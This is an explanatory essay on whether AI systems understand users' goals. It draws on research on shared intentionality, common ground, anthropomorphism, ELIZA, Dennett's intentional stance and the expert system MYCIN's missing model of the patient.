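# Do AI systems understand what their users are trying to accomplish?

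## What does it take to share another person's goal?

Many computer systems are built to help people do things. A route planner finds the way to an address, an expert system gives specialist advice by applying rules from human experts, and a chatbot drafts a letter on request. People readily talk about these systems as if they understood what the user wanted. Whether they do, and in what sense, depends partly on the machines and partly on what it means to understand someone's goal. Psychologists and philosophers spent decades trying to work out what that means, mostly without machines in mind, because it is hard to explain even how one person takes up another's goal.

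Suppose a driver needs medicine from a pharmacy that closes at six. She types the address into a route planner, which uses a map and current traffic to compute the fastest route, and computes another if an accident blocks the road. This helps her reach the address, but the calculation doesn't include the closing time or her need for medicine. Her brother, in the passenger seat, knows why they are going. At half past five, with traffic at a standstill, he remembers a different pharmacy two streets away and suggests trying it. His suggestion helps her get the medicine, even though it takes her to a different address.

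In *The knowledge illusion*, the cognitive scientists Sloman and Fernbach (2017) argue that no machine can do what the brother does. People can take up a goal together, an ability psychologists call shared intentionality. Sloman and Fernbach think computers lack this ability and show no sign of acquiring it.

### Goals and intentions

In *Understanding and sharing intentions*, the developmental psychologists Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues (2005) explain intentional action with the example of someone who wants to open a closed box. Her goal is the state of affairs she wants to bring about, which here is an open box. She checks the situation, including whether the box has a lock, and chooses a way of opening it based on what she sees, knows and can do. Her intention is the plan she has chosen and committed herself to in pursuit of the goal. Under this definition, which comes from the philosopher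 Michael Bratman, an intention includes both the goal and the means. The same movement can therefore be two different actions, depending on the goal. Someone who cuts up a box may be opening it or making kindling.

A person pursuing a goal acts and then watches what happens. She is pleased if she succeeds, disappointed if she fails, and surprised if something happens by accident. After failing, she usually tries again. An onlooker can use these reactions as evidence of what she wanted.

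Tomasello and colleagues take this loop of aiming, acting and checking from cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems. Their stock example is a thermostat, which has a thermometer, a reference value that a human has set, say 25 degrees, and the ability to switch a heater or cooler on and off. So even a very simple machine has a goal in a thin sense. But the thermostat doesn't weigh one plan against another, so it has no intentions in Bratman's sense.

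Goals also form a hierarchy. To open the box with a key, the person needs the key in her hand, so she has to walk to the drawer, open it, fetch the key and come back. She wants the box open because it holds a birthday present from Uncle Ralph. Each level is a means to the one above it, so the higher levels explain why she does something and the lower levels explain how. Reaching the pharmacy's address is in the middle of a similar hierarchy, above the individual turns and below getting the medicine. People who ask for help tend to name one level and leave the others unsaid.

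A goal can also include who does the thing and with whom, which makes helping harder. Suppose a child walks up to the box with a new pair of scissors. She may just want the box open, or she may want to cut it open herself with those scissors. Tomasello and colleagues propose an easy way to test this by opening the box before she gets there and seeing whether she is happy.

### Why reading intentions is not enough

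Infants work out other people's goals before they can talk. In one experiment that Tomasello and colleagues review, an adult handing toys to infants sometimes held one back to tease them and sometimes could not get one out of its container. From nine months, but not at six, the infants were more impatient when he was teasing. By 14 months, infants take account of why someone chose a particular plan. When an adult switched on a light with his head although his hands were free, many infants copied him. They did so less often when he had needed his hands to hold a blanket around his shoulders.

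Chimpanzees can do much of this too. When a human failed to pass them food through a hole in a plastic wall, they gestured more and left sooner if he was unwilling, but waited patiently if he was willing but clumsy. Low-ranking chimpanzees also prefer to go for food that a dominant animal cannot see, which suggests that they can tell what the dominant animal will try to take. Tomasello and colleagues conclude that apes understand that others pursue goals, though they acknowledge that some researchers think apes only track behaviour.

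But chimpanzees do not collaborate as humans do. Tomasello and colleagues find it "almost unimaginable" that two of them would spontaneously carry something together or help each other make a tool. They favour the interpretation that even when chimpanzees hunt monkeys in a group, each animal assesses the state of the chase and does what is best for itself. If apes can read goals and still do not collaborate as humans do, something besides reading goals must explain human collaboration, and Tomasello and colleagues propose two additions.

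One requirement is a motivation to share feelings, attention and goals with others for its own sake. When twelve-month-olds point at something, they are satisfied if an adult looks back and forth between them and the object and says something nice about it, but not if the adult only looks at the object or only smiles at them.

The other addition is what Tomasello and colleagues call a dialogic cognitive representation, a way of representing the joint activity. When two people open the box together, one holds it steady while the other cuts. Each keeps both roles in mind in a single picture, as if from above, so they could swap roles or help each other. The goal changes as well. Each wants the box open, wants the two of them to open it together, and wants the other to want this too.

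### What happens when a partner stops

Commitment to a joint goal is hard to observe while the joint activity is going well. Two people pulling on opposite ends of a tube look much the same whether they share a goal or each just wants what is inside. Warneken, Chen and Tomasello (2006) therefore had one partner stop in their study, *Cooperative Activities in Young Children and Chimpanzees*.

They tested 32 children, half aged 18 months and half aged 24 months, and three young, human-raised chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo. Each of the four tasks needed two players at once. Two tasks had a prize. In one, a toy lay inside a long tube that opened only if someone pulled at each end. In the other, one player had to push a cylinder up from below and hold it there while the other reached in. The remaining two were games with no prize. In one, the players bounced a wooden block on a trampoline that collapsed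 unless both held it. In the other, one player sent a block down one of two chutes for the partner to catch in a tin can. For the chimpanzees, food replaced the toys, a lifting door replaced the cylinder, and the partner was a caretaker they knew well. Partway through a trial, the adult partner stopped playing for 15 seconds, whatever the child or chimpanzee did.

The children faced 249 of these interruptions. On average, they communicated with the adult in 60 per cent of them at 18 months and 64 per cent at 24 months, by pointing at the apparatus, pushing the tube towards him or, especially among the older children, telling him what to do. Every child did this at least once. The chimpanzees faced 22 interruptions and never communicated with their partner. In eleven they mostly tried to carry on alone, in eight they gave up on the task, and in three they waited. Warneken and colleagues interpret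 the children's behaviour as an attempt to restore a shared goal that the adult had abandoned, and conclude that the chimpanzees had never formed one.

Three chimpanzees is a very small sample. Warneken and colleagues also could not reliably code where the chimpanzees were looking, so they may have missed appeals made only by glancing, and the games may have bored the animals. They admit that they cannot fully exclude another explanation of the children's behavior, that the children treated the adult as a "social tool" that had stopped working. They answer that 30 of the 32 children put a toy back into the apparatus after getting it out, apparently to keep playing. A child who used the adult only to get the toy would have had little reason to do that.

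Researchers disagree about whether only humans share goals. The entry on shared intentionality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports comparative studies suggesting that chimpanzees and orangutans may also form joint agencies and make joint commitments. The experiment's method is useful whichever side is right, because it provides a behavioural sign of a shared goal. Someone who shares a goal notices when their partner drops out and tries to bring them back.

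### Bratman: plans that mesh

Philosophers have tried to say exactly what two people must have in their heads when they act together. The best-known account is Bratman's. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists the three features that the original account required: the parties respond to each other, they have a commitment to the joint activity, and they have a commitment to supporting each other in it. A later version, Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, sets out the states of mind behind these features, for two people who share an intention to travel to Boston:

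1. Each intends that the two of them travel to Boston together.
2. Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the boot of the car does not qualify.
3. Each intends that they do so through sub-plans that mesh, and by responding to each other along the way.
4. Each will keep the intention, other things being equal, if and only if the other does.
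5. All of this is out in the open between them.

Sub-plans mesh when it is possible to carry all of them out. *Shared Agency*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two people whose sub-plans do not mesh. Both intend to paint the house together, but one plans to paint it green all over and the other purple all over. They will not share an intention until each is ready to adjust.

The fourth condition answers a puzzle. It seems that I can intend only what is up to me, and whether *we* go to Boston is partly up to you. Bratman replies that I can still intend that we go if I know that your intention depends on mine, because I can then be confident enough that we will go, even though you remain free to change your mind.

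The account also explains why people who act together help each other. If one traveller knows that the other cannot manage the luggage, he has a reason to carry some of it because he intends for her to get there too, even if his reasons for the trip differ from hers.

*Bratman on Shared Intentional Action*, a set of course notes from Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, gives the example of two people who are going to cook dinner together. Their shared intention leads them to bring ingredients that go together and to prepare things in the right order, and it gives them a framework for arguing about the menu. According to the notes, Bratman first offered his conditions for shared intention as both necessary and sufficient, but later claimed only that they are sufficient. Two parties who fail to meet the conditions might therefore still share an intention in some other way.

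Small children are the obvious test of Bratman's account, on which the travellers have intentions about each other's intentions, and even about the sub-plans of those intentions. One objection is that two- and three-year-olds cannot think anything so complicated. In *Joint Action and Development*, Butterfill (2012) calls this objection weak as it stands, because psychologists disagree about when the relevant abilities appear. Butterfill prefers an objection based on several psychologists' view that children learn to understand minds partly by doing things together. If doing things together already required a sophisticated grasp of other people's plans, it could not explain how children acquire that grasp.

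Butterfill proposes a second, less demanding kind of joint action, in which the parties' actions aim together at a single goal without any shared intention in Bratman's sense. He does not conclude that Bratman is wrong about adults. Even adults, though, can coordinate with very little thought about each other's intentions. Colleagues who always meet for lunch at the same place and time, for example, only have to fix a date. Such habits are no longer enough when the aim is new, the circumstances are unusual or the partner is a stranger. Bratman replies that the complicated contents of a shared intention can be implicit. Someone may consciously think only that we are doing this together, and have the rest as dispositions, such as being annoyed with himself when he lets the other down.

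### Gilbert: a commitment neither can drop alone

The philosopher Margaret Gilbert thinks Bratman is wrong to build shared intentions out of personal ones. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, Gilbert (2009) imagines that Alice asks Ben about his afternoon, and Ben gestures towards Celia and says that they are going shopping. If Alice took this to mean that Ben and Celia each intend to go shopping, Ben would correct her, because he meant "*we* intend to". For Gilbert, people share an intention when they have a joint commitment to intend something "as a body". A brief exchange can create this commitment. If Gina asks Harry whether they should go to the library this afternoon and Harry says "Sure", they have a shared intention.

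People who act together also owe each other something. In Gilbert's best-known example, Jack and Sue are out for a walk together when Jack gets so far ahead that Sue cannot keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, which she would not be if he were a stranger who happened to be walking the same way. Jack also cannot just leave. Gilbert (2022) writes in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* that each party needs the concurrence of the others to leave the activity early.

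Bratman accepts that obligations usually accompany shared intentions but denies that they are essential. He imagines a string quartet whose members insist that they owe each other nothing, yet can still play together. He also argues that people who raid a village together surely have no moral obligation to do their share of the looting. Gilbert responds that the obligations she means are not moral. Other critics find her rule against leaving too strict, or suspect that her account is circular, since two people who openly express their readiness to each other already seem to be doing something together.

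The dispute between Bratman and Gilbert is unresolved. On Bratman's account, sharing a goal depends on whether your plans and mine fit together and would still do so if circumstances changed, while on Gilbert's it depends on whether I would have grounds for complaint if you walked off.

### Common ground

Both accounts assume that the parties know what they are doing together, and know that they both know. In *Grounding in Communication*, the psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991) describe how people establish this shared knowledge in conversation. Common ground is what the parties know or assume, and know they share. Grounding is the process of building it by acknowledging, checking, asking and repairing misunderstandings.

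Clark and Brennan analyse a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, and stumbles over the last words. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara then answers that they do not. For Clark and Brennan, Alan had only presented his question when he finished the sentence. To succeed in asking it, he also needed Barbara to accept it by giving him evidence that she had understood, and she had to check one phrase before she could do that.

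People in conversation try to reach the point where both believe that the listener has understood well enough for current purposes, even if not perfectly. They look for positive evidence of this rather than assuming that silence means success. Clark and Brennan describe the three most common forms of evidence: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn (such as an answer to a question), and continued attention. A fitting answer is usually very good evidence, but an unfitting one reveals a misunderstanding, as when Groucho Marx tells Chico that he wants him to meet Mr. Jones and Chico asks where.

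When the brother in the car says "the other one's closer", his sister understands him at once. The sentence contains very little information, but she can fill in the rest because they both know about the medicine and the closing time, and each knows that the other knows.

### Inferring, adopting and sharing

The brother did three things, and a helper can do some of them without the others. *Inferring* a goal means working out what someone wants from their words, their actions and the situation. *Adopting* a goal means letting another person's goal govern your own choices, even in situations nobody foresaw. *Sharing* a goal means pursuing it together, with both parties committed to it and aware of their mutual commitment.

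An agent can infer another's goal without adopting it. A low-ranking chimpanzee works out which piece of food the dominant animal will go for, then takes the other piece. A good swindler uses his precise knowledge of what his victim wants to cheat him.

A person can adopt someone's goal without sharing it. Suppose a neighbour sees the driver rush out, guesses why, and calls the pharmacy to ask if someone can wait for her. The pharmacist can't, but offers to leave the medicine at the petrol station next door, and the neighbour agrees because she will still get it. Her goal has guided his response to a change neither of them expected. But the driver doesn't know he is helping, so she can't rely on him or correct him if he has guessed wrong. She also would have had no grounds for complaint if he had hung up halfway through the call.

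A person can also be useful without doing any of this. A courier who drives to an address because it is on his list doesn't need to know or care what the customer wants the parcel for. That difference between him and the neighbour starts to matter if the address is wrong.

### Sloman and Fernbach's argument

To make their case, Sloman and Fernbach use the example of a navigation device. In *The Perils of Letting Machines into the Hive Mind* (Nautilus, 2017), an extract from the book, they praise what such devices can do and then list three things they do not do. A navigation device does not take the long way round when the driver is going to her parents' house and would prefer to be late. It does not choose the road by the lake when the sunset is particularly beautiful, or suggest staying home when traffic is very bad. Arriving late would change how the driver carries out her plan, the lake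 road would add a goal she never mentioned, and staying home would abandon the trip.

The argument that they build on these examples has roughly the following steps.

1. To share a person's goal, a helper must work out that person's intentions, make them its own, and on that basis arrive at novel suggestions.
2. A machine can only follow its program. It could do any of the three things in the examples, but someone would have to program that behaviour in. In a situation that the designer did not think of and the program cannot handle, the machine will do the wrong thing.
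3. Sharing a goal also takes common ground, and a machine and its user have this only in the most primitive sense. The machine can ask whether the goal is A, B or C and respond to the answer. That is not an agreement about what the two of them know and are doing, and it would not justify the machine in pursuing some new objective at the last second.
4. To coordinate with others in the way that sharing requires, one has to be aware of what one knows and what they know, and able to reflect on one's own thinking and on theirs.
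5. No one knows how to program a computer to be aware.
6. Therefore no machine can share intentionality. A machine is a tool and not a collaborator.

Sloman and Fernbach use "intentions" more broadly than Bratman does, to cover a person's goals, desires and understanding of how to satisfy them. The second step allows that a device might one day drive past the lake at sunset, but they argue that the idea would then have come from a programmer. They offer the fourth step as a suspicion about why shared intentionality has been so hard to program, but they state their conclusion without qualification. They write that people do not collaborate with machines any more than with sheep, and that in this respect AI tools have more in common with a microwave oven than with another human being.

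Sloman and Fernbach draw one conclusion about the distant future and another about anyone who uses a machine now. In the book, they say they are not too worried about a hostile superintelligence, because machines that cannot share attention and goals will never understand people well enough to outsmart them. In the Nautilus extract, they describe an implicit contract in which the machine will do what it can and the user has to make sure she has told it her goal. She also has to watch for anything the designer did not foresee. Sloman and Fernbach think people easily forget to keep watch, and they give the example of drivers who followed their navigation devices into water.

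## Why do people assume that a machine grasps what they want?

The drivers who followed their navigation devices into water presumably knew that the devices were computers with maps. They still relied on the devices as they might on a passenger who could see the road and wanted them to arrive safely. Several mental habits lead people to make this mistake, and most of these habits work well when people deal with each other.

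### Seeing goals in moving shapes

People need very little evidence before they see a goal. In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Heider and Simmel showed students a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a section that opens and closes like a door. They made the film by moving cardboard cutouts slightly between exposures.

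In the first experiment, 34 women watched the film twice and wrote down what happened. Only one described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, and even she was calling the large triangle "he" by the end. The others all saw living things, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man is expecting a girl, she arrives with another man, the two men fight, and the girl hides in a room until she can get away.

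A second group of 36 were told to treat the shapes as people, so their answers can't show that anyone does this unprompted. But they agreed surprisingly closely about the shapes' characters and motives. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, mean or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. Heider and Simmel attribute this agreement to the timing of the movements. The disc goes inside while the triangles are fighting, so viewers see it as hiding.

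In a third experiment, Heider and Simmel ran their film backwards for 44 women, and all but two still described human actions. This suggests that viewers weren't simply recognising the fight and chase staged in the film, although the questions encouraged such descriptions by asking what kind of person each shape was. The stories varied much more than before. One was about a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another was about a husband and wife quarrelling over their child. *When shapes are more than shapes* describes how Ratajska and colleagues later extended the original finding, using plots without conflict and other kinds of shapes in clips of 13 to 23 seconds.

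*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reviews several explanations of why people anthropomorphize, including one from Justin Barrett, who studies the cognitive origins of religion. Barrett argues that the human mechanism for detecting agents is overactive because failing to notice a predator could be fatal, while mistaking a bush in the wind for one wasted only a little time.

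A machine has to respond to people to give them the impression that it knows what they want. The triangle in Heider and Simmel's film couldn't respond to the students who watched it, and none of them thought it knew what she herself wanted.

### How ELIZA produced its replies

In *ELIZA* (1966), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that held typed conversations in English. A separate script supplied its keywords and rules. The best-known script imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to keep talking by turning their own words back to them.

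Weizenbaum shows what the program does when a user types "You are very helpful":

1. It scans the sentence from left to right for keywords and finds only "you". During the scan it also swaps "you" for "I", which gives "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first pattern listed under "you", which requires the words "I remind you of". The sentence doesn't contain them, so the pattern fails.
3. It tries the second pattern, which is any words at all, then "I", then "are", then any words at all. This one fits. It divides the sentence into four parts, of which the first is empty and the last is "very helpful".
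4. It takes the first reply listed with that pattern, "What makes you think I am", and adds the fourth part. The user reads "What makes you think I am very helpful".
5. It records which reply it has used, so that the next sentence to fit the pattern will get a different one.

The program does this without using the meaning of "very helpful". Weizenbaum makes the same point about another rule, which turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH is. When a sentence contains several keywords, the program uses the one the script's author ranked highest. When it contains none, the program can reply with a stock phrase such as "Please go on".

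The program also has a cleverer fallback for sentences that contain no keyword. It stores reworded versions of some earlier sentences in which "my" was the top keyword, and it can bring one back. This probably explains the most impressive moment in the conversation that Weizenbaum published. A woman has said that her boyfriend made her come there, and later that her father is afraid of everybody. When she then types the single word "Bullies", which contains no keyword, the program asks whether this has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. It had stored that sentence because she said "my boyfriend", but the question reads as if a therapist had noticed a theme in her relations with men.

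The machine's half of the published conversation seems genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes how a team got the original code running again and, using a corrected copy of the 1966 script, reproduced the dialogue except in two places. The human half is less certain, because Berry and Ciston (2024) found earlier versions in the archives in which the woman's lines differ. They conclude that someone tidied up the text before publication.

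In a famous story, Weizenbaum says that his secretary had watched him work on his program ELIZA for months and knew what it was, yet after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that very short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Her request is weak evidence for that, because people also want privacy when they write a diary, and they don't think that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum's remark in his 1966 paper that some users were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human would be better evidence, but he gives no numbers.

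Users understandably believed that ELIZA understood them. People normally take a fitting reply as a sign of understanding, and ELIZA's replies usually fitted because it built them out of the user's own words. Weizenbaum acknowledged that one of the program's main objectives so far had been to conceal its lack of understanding. He thought a useful successor would have to reveal what it had misunderstood. He also proposed testing whether the program could draw valid conclusions from what someone told it, which is harder than keeping a conversation going.

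### The listener supplies the purpose

ELIZA's users supplied much of its apparent understanding themselves, and the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation helps explain how. Grice observed that conversations are usually cooperative to some degree. Each participant expects the others to say what the shared purpose of the conversation requires at that point. This expectation, which Grice called the cooperative principle, lets people communicate much more than they say. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of someone who hears "Could you close the door?" and gets up to close it instead of answering "Yes."

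In Grice's own example, a driver says he has run out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage around the corner. She doesn't say the garage is open. But he assumes she is trying to help, and mentioning a closed garage wouldn't help, so he concludes that she thinks it is open and has petrol to sell. *Grice on Implicature*, a lecture handout, adds the condition that the speaker must think she and the hearer both know he can work this out. If she knew the garage was closed, he can fairly say she misled him, even though what she said was true.

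Readers make the same inference about a computer's output, and Weizenbaum chose the psychiatric setting to take advantage of it. If a patient says that he went for a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. He may also credit the psychiatrist with background knowledge, insight and reasoning ability. These assumptions are the patient's own contribution to the conversation.

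The inference can also be half right. Suppose the route planner tells the woman driving to the pharmacy to leave the main road, for no reason she can see. If her brother had suggested it, she would conclude that he had heard about an accident ahead and was trying to get her there before six. The planner may well have data about an accident but has none about her deadline, yet the same instruction from it seems to convey both.

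### Who anthropomorphises, and when

The same person may treat one machine as a partner but not another. The psychologists Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo tried to explain this variation in *On Seeing Human* (2007), which proposes that three factors govern anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. The first is how readily knowledge about people comes to mind and seems to apply. People know human minds better than any other kind, so they fall back on that knowledge when something looks, moves or talks like a person. The second is the wish to understand and predict one's surroundings, which is strongest when a thing behaves unpredictably and its behaviour matters. The third is the wish for company.

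Epley, Cacioppo and two colleagues found some support for the third factor in *Creating Social Connection Through Inferential Reproduction* (2008). They described gadgets to people, including an alarm clock on wheels that runs away from its owner, and lonelier people were more inclined to attribute minds to the gadgets. The gadget result was only a correlation. Culture also matters. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Spatola and colleagues in which people judged interpretations of scenes between humans and robots. Among East Asian participants, a belief in spirits in nature went with attributing thought but not emotion to the robots. Among Western participants, it went with attributing emotion but not thought.

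A chatbot can engage all three of Epley's factors at once. It talks, few of its users know how it works, and it is available for company at any hour. Freire and colleagues focus on the talking. Until recently, almost all the fluent, original prose people read came from a person who meant something by it. Freire and colleagues propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in such prose, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud, and warn that knowing one is dealing with a computer may not dispel the impression. Ordinary grammar may reinforce it, because a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" puts the program in the place of a speaker.

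The philosophers Cappelen and Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, point out that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with the 1960s program ELIZA but persists with a language model. This could mean that the impression is now correct, but Freire and colleagues reply that better performance might simply make the illusion stronger. The impression would persist in either case, so only tests of the models themselves can show how well they work out what a user wants.

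### Losing track of who knows what

Sloman and Fernbach start from a different weakness, which is that people keep poor track of where knowledge is. In *You Do Not Think Alone*, an interview with the journalist Gareth Cook, Sloman describes how the psychologist Frank Keil and his students demonstrated this. They asked people to rate how well they understood zippers, toilets and ballpoint pens, and the average rating was near the middle of a seven-point scale. Keil then asked people to explain how the things worked. Most could not, and when he asked them all to rate their understanding again, the average was lower. Sloman says he and his colleagues have repeated the result many times, with political policies as well as objects.

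Sloman and Fernbach call this the knowledge illusion. They argue that people mistake knowledge they can access, in other people's heads or in books, for knowledge they have. The internet makes a great deal of knowledge easy to access. In an experiment described in their Nautilus extract, they asked some people to look up answers to simple questions about finance, such as what a stock share is. Everyone then played an investment game where that information didn't help, and could bet on how well they would do. The people who had searched first bet a lot more than the others but played no better, so they ended up with less money.

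The extract gives no sample sizes or amounts, so it is hard to judge how large the effect was. This evidence is still more convincing than the extract's other example, in which Sloman, Fernbach and Adrian Ward asked doctors and nurses on Reddit about patients who look up their symptoms before an appointment. The doctors and nurses reported that these patients know little more than others but are highly confident, though they may better remember the patients who argued with them.

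These experiments measure what people believe about their own knowledge, not whether they think a machine knows their goal. In the interview, Sloman goes further and says that disasters have happened because people sometimes treat technology as if it shared their goals, but neither Keil's experiments nor the investment game tested that. The link between the two beliefs is probably indirect. Someone who wrongly thinks she understands how a device works has less reason to ask what it leaves out.

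A related bias, which economists call the curse of knowledge, seems to be a better explanation, though the Nautilus extract mentions it only briefly. People who know something find it hard to imagine that others don't. Someone who taps out the rhythm of a tune can hear the melody in her head, and is surprised when her listener can't name it. Similarly, the driver's need for medicine is so obvious to her on the way to the pharmacy that she may not realize she has given the planner only an address.

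### Judging a language model by its answers

A language model gives users many more cues than a route planner did, and some of them are misleading. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them even more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to express doubt where the model's internal probabilities were low, people's estimates improved. Although the models tested, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are long out of date, the study shows a tendency in readers to treat length as a sign of knowledge.

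After seeing a model do one thing well, users also have to guess what else it can do. Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 such guesses across 79 tasks. The guesses followed predictable patterns, but the models' actual strengths and weaknesses did not match them. Strong performance on some questions persuaded people to trust a model on others where it failed. As a result, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to use it for, especially when mistakes had serious consequences.

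Guesses of this kind work fairly well for people because human abilities tend to occur together. A solicitor who can explain eviction law clearly will normally also ask when the client has to leave. A user who gets an equally clear explanation from a chatbot may assume that it is just as concerned with her situation. Neither study tested that assumption, since both were about correct answers rather than goals. But it has the same form as the guesses that Vafa and colleagues recorded, and a long, fluent reply encourages it in the same way.

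### When attributing goals works

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) argues in *Intentional Systems* that attributing goals to a machine is often the best way to predict what it will do. He describes three ways a person playing chess against a computer could predict its next move. From the physical stance, she would trace the electrical events inside the machine, which is possible in principle but far too difficult in practice. From the design stance, she would work through its program and assume that everything functions as designed, but even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complicated for their own designers to do that. That leaves the intentional stance, in which she asks which move would be most rational for something that has the computer's information and wants to win.

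Dennett treats the choice of stance as practical. The player is free to refuse to treat the computer as having aims, and "accept its checkmates". She can also switch stances to suit the task, and return to the physical stance if the machine breaks down. Treating something as having aims is justified only where it improves predictions. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of a lectern that supposedly wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world. The lectern does stay put, but everyone could predict that without attributing a desire to it.

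We can predict the computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win, but the player may want something else, such as to unwind after work or to show her daughter how a knight moves. The computer will still take her queen. Similarly, we can predict almost everything the route planner does by assuming that it wants to reach the address as fast as possible. Assuming that it wants the user to get her medicine gives the same predictions while the pharmacy is open, but a wrong prediction once it has closed.

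In Dennett's example, a thermostat can be said to believe that the room is too cold and to want it warmer, though it has no concept of heat or of a room, because the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagines giving it more connections to the world. He adds an eye that can spot people shivering, an ear so that they can tell it how cold it is, and some geography, and he has it buy its own fuel and check the weather stripping. With each addition, it could do fewer other jobs without being rebuilt, until it makes sense to say that it has beliefs about this very room.

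Dennett disagrees here with those who say that a machine only behaves *as if* it had beliefs. For him, any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in many situations truly has beliefs. Someone who accepts this can still deny that the route planner grasps the driver's goal, because knowing that goal doesn't help predict what the planner does. For a machine to have some grasp of a user's goal by the same standard, its behaviour would have to follow the goal in cases where carrying out the instruction wouldn't achieve it, as the brother's did when he suggested a different pharmacy.

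For many purposes, it doesn't matter which goal a person attributes to a machine. Weizenbaum (1967) argues in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* that how much understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that even people can't understand each other completely. On an ordinary trip, the driver's goal and the route planner's lead to the same turns, so she loses nothing by thinking of the planner as her helper. The attribution starts to mislead her when she relies on the planner to account for something she never told it, or when circumstances change and going to the address will no longer get her what she wants.

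People may keep assuming that a machine understands what they want even after it makes a mistake. Dennett notes that when a prediction about a person fails, people first suppose that he didn't hear or didn't know some relevant fact, and only much later question whether he is rational. Such excuses are usually justified for people. A driver who makes them for her route planner can explain away a strange turn by supposing that the planner knows about something further up the road.

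## What did expert systems and early software assistants miss about their users?

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers built expert systems, the best of which outdid most professionals within a narrow field. Critics mostly accepted this, but they complained that a program could contain a great deal of knowledge about bacteria or photocopiers and almost none about the person using it or what they wanted the advice for.

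### How MYCIN reached its advice

MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. It used several hundred rules. Under one rule, MYCIN concluded that an organism was *Bacteroides*, a common gut bacterium, if it was rod-shaped, grew without oxygen and was gram-negative, meaning that it lost the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain. This conclusion had a certainty factor of 0.6, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

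The program reasoned backwards from what it had to find out:

1. To recommend a drug, it had to know which organisms needed treatment, and for that it had to know what each organism was.
2. It collected every rule that could conclude anything about an organism's identity, including the *Bacteroides* rule.
3. It went through the conditions of each rule. The *Bacteroides* rule needed the result of the stain, so MYCIN checked whether it already had that result, and if not, whether another rule could supply it.
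4. If no rule could, it asked the doctor.

UT Austin's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* presents this as a short algorithm in which questioning the user is the last resort. Lecture slides from MIT show how MYCIN combined rules that supported the same conclusion. If one rule supports a conclusion with certainty 0.4 and a second with 0.3, the second closes three tenths of the gap between 0.4 and 1, so the total is 0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.58. The order of the rules does not matter, and partial support can never push the total past 1.

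A doctor could ask why MYCIN had requested information about the stain, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. It could therefore report its own goals, in the limited sense that a thermostat has a goal. These goals were all steps towards identifying an organism and choosing a drug, and the programmers had set them before any doctor used the program.

### McCarthy's cholera patient

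John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, admired MYCIN. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), he reports that when doctors used it as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists in bacterial diseases. But he thought MYCIN, like nearly all expert systems, was brittle. These systems were hard to extend beyond what their designers had in mind, and they usually gave no warning when someone used them beyond their limits.

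His example is a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. Given this information, MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera kills by draining the body of fluid, and unless a doctor replaced the fluid at once, the patient would most likely die long before the two weeks were up. MYCIN's designers built it for infections of the blood and the lining of the brain, so its lack of good advice about an intestinal infection is unsurprising, but it still gave advice, and in the same form as its good advice.

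McCarthy traces the failure to what MYCIN's variables could represent. They could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. In a sense even the patient was missing, because MYCIN asked many questions about the patient but had no way to compare one patient with another. A doctor treats an infection so that the patient will recover. MYCIN represented the infection and its treatment but not the recovery, much as the route planner in the earlier example had the pharmacy's address but no entry for the medicine.

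Another part of the lecture, *Common Sense Knowledge*, describes what else this ruled out. MYCIN used facts about the patient to recommend a treatment, without predicting what the treatment would do. So a doctor could not ask it what would happen if she gave penicillin, or when the patient might go home. Its advice could help only if somebody acted on it, but it had no model of the doctor for considering what she would do next. It also could not allow for a patient who won't take a foul-tasting medicine until someone persuades him that he needs it. McCarthy concludes that any program that has to cooperate with people must be able to represent their knowledge, goals, intentions and abilities.

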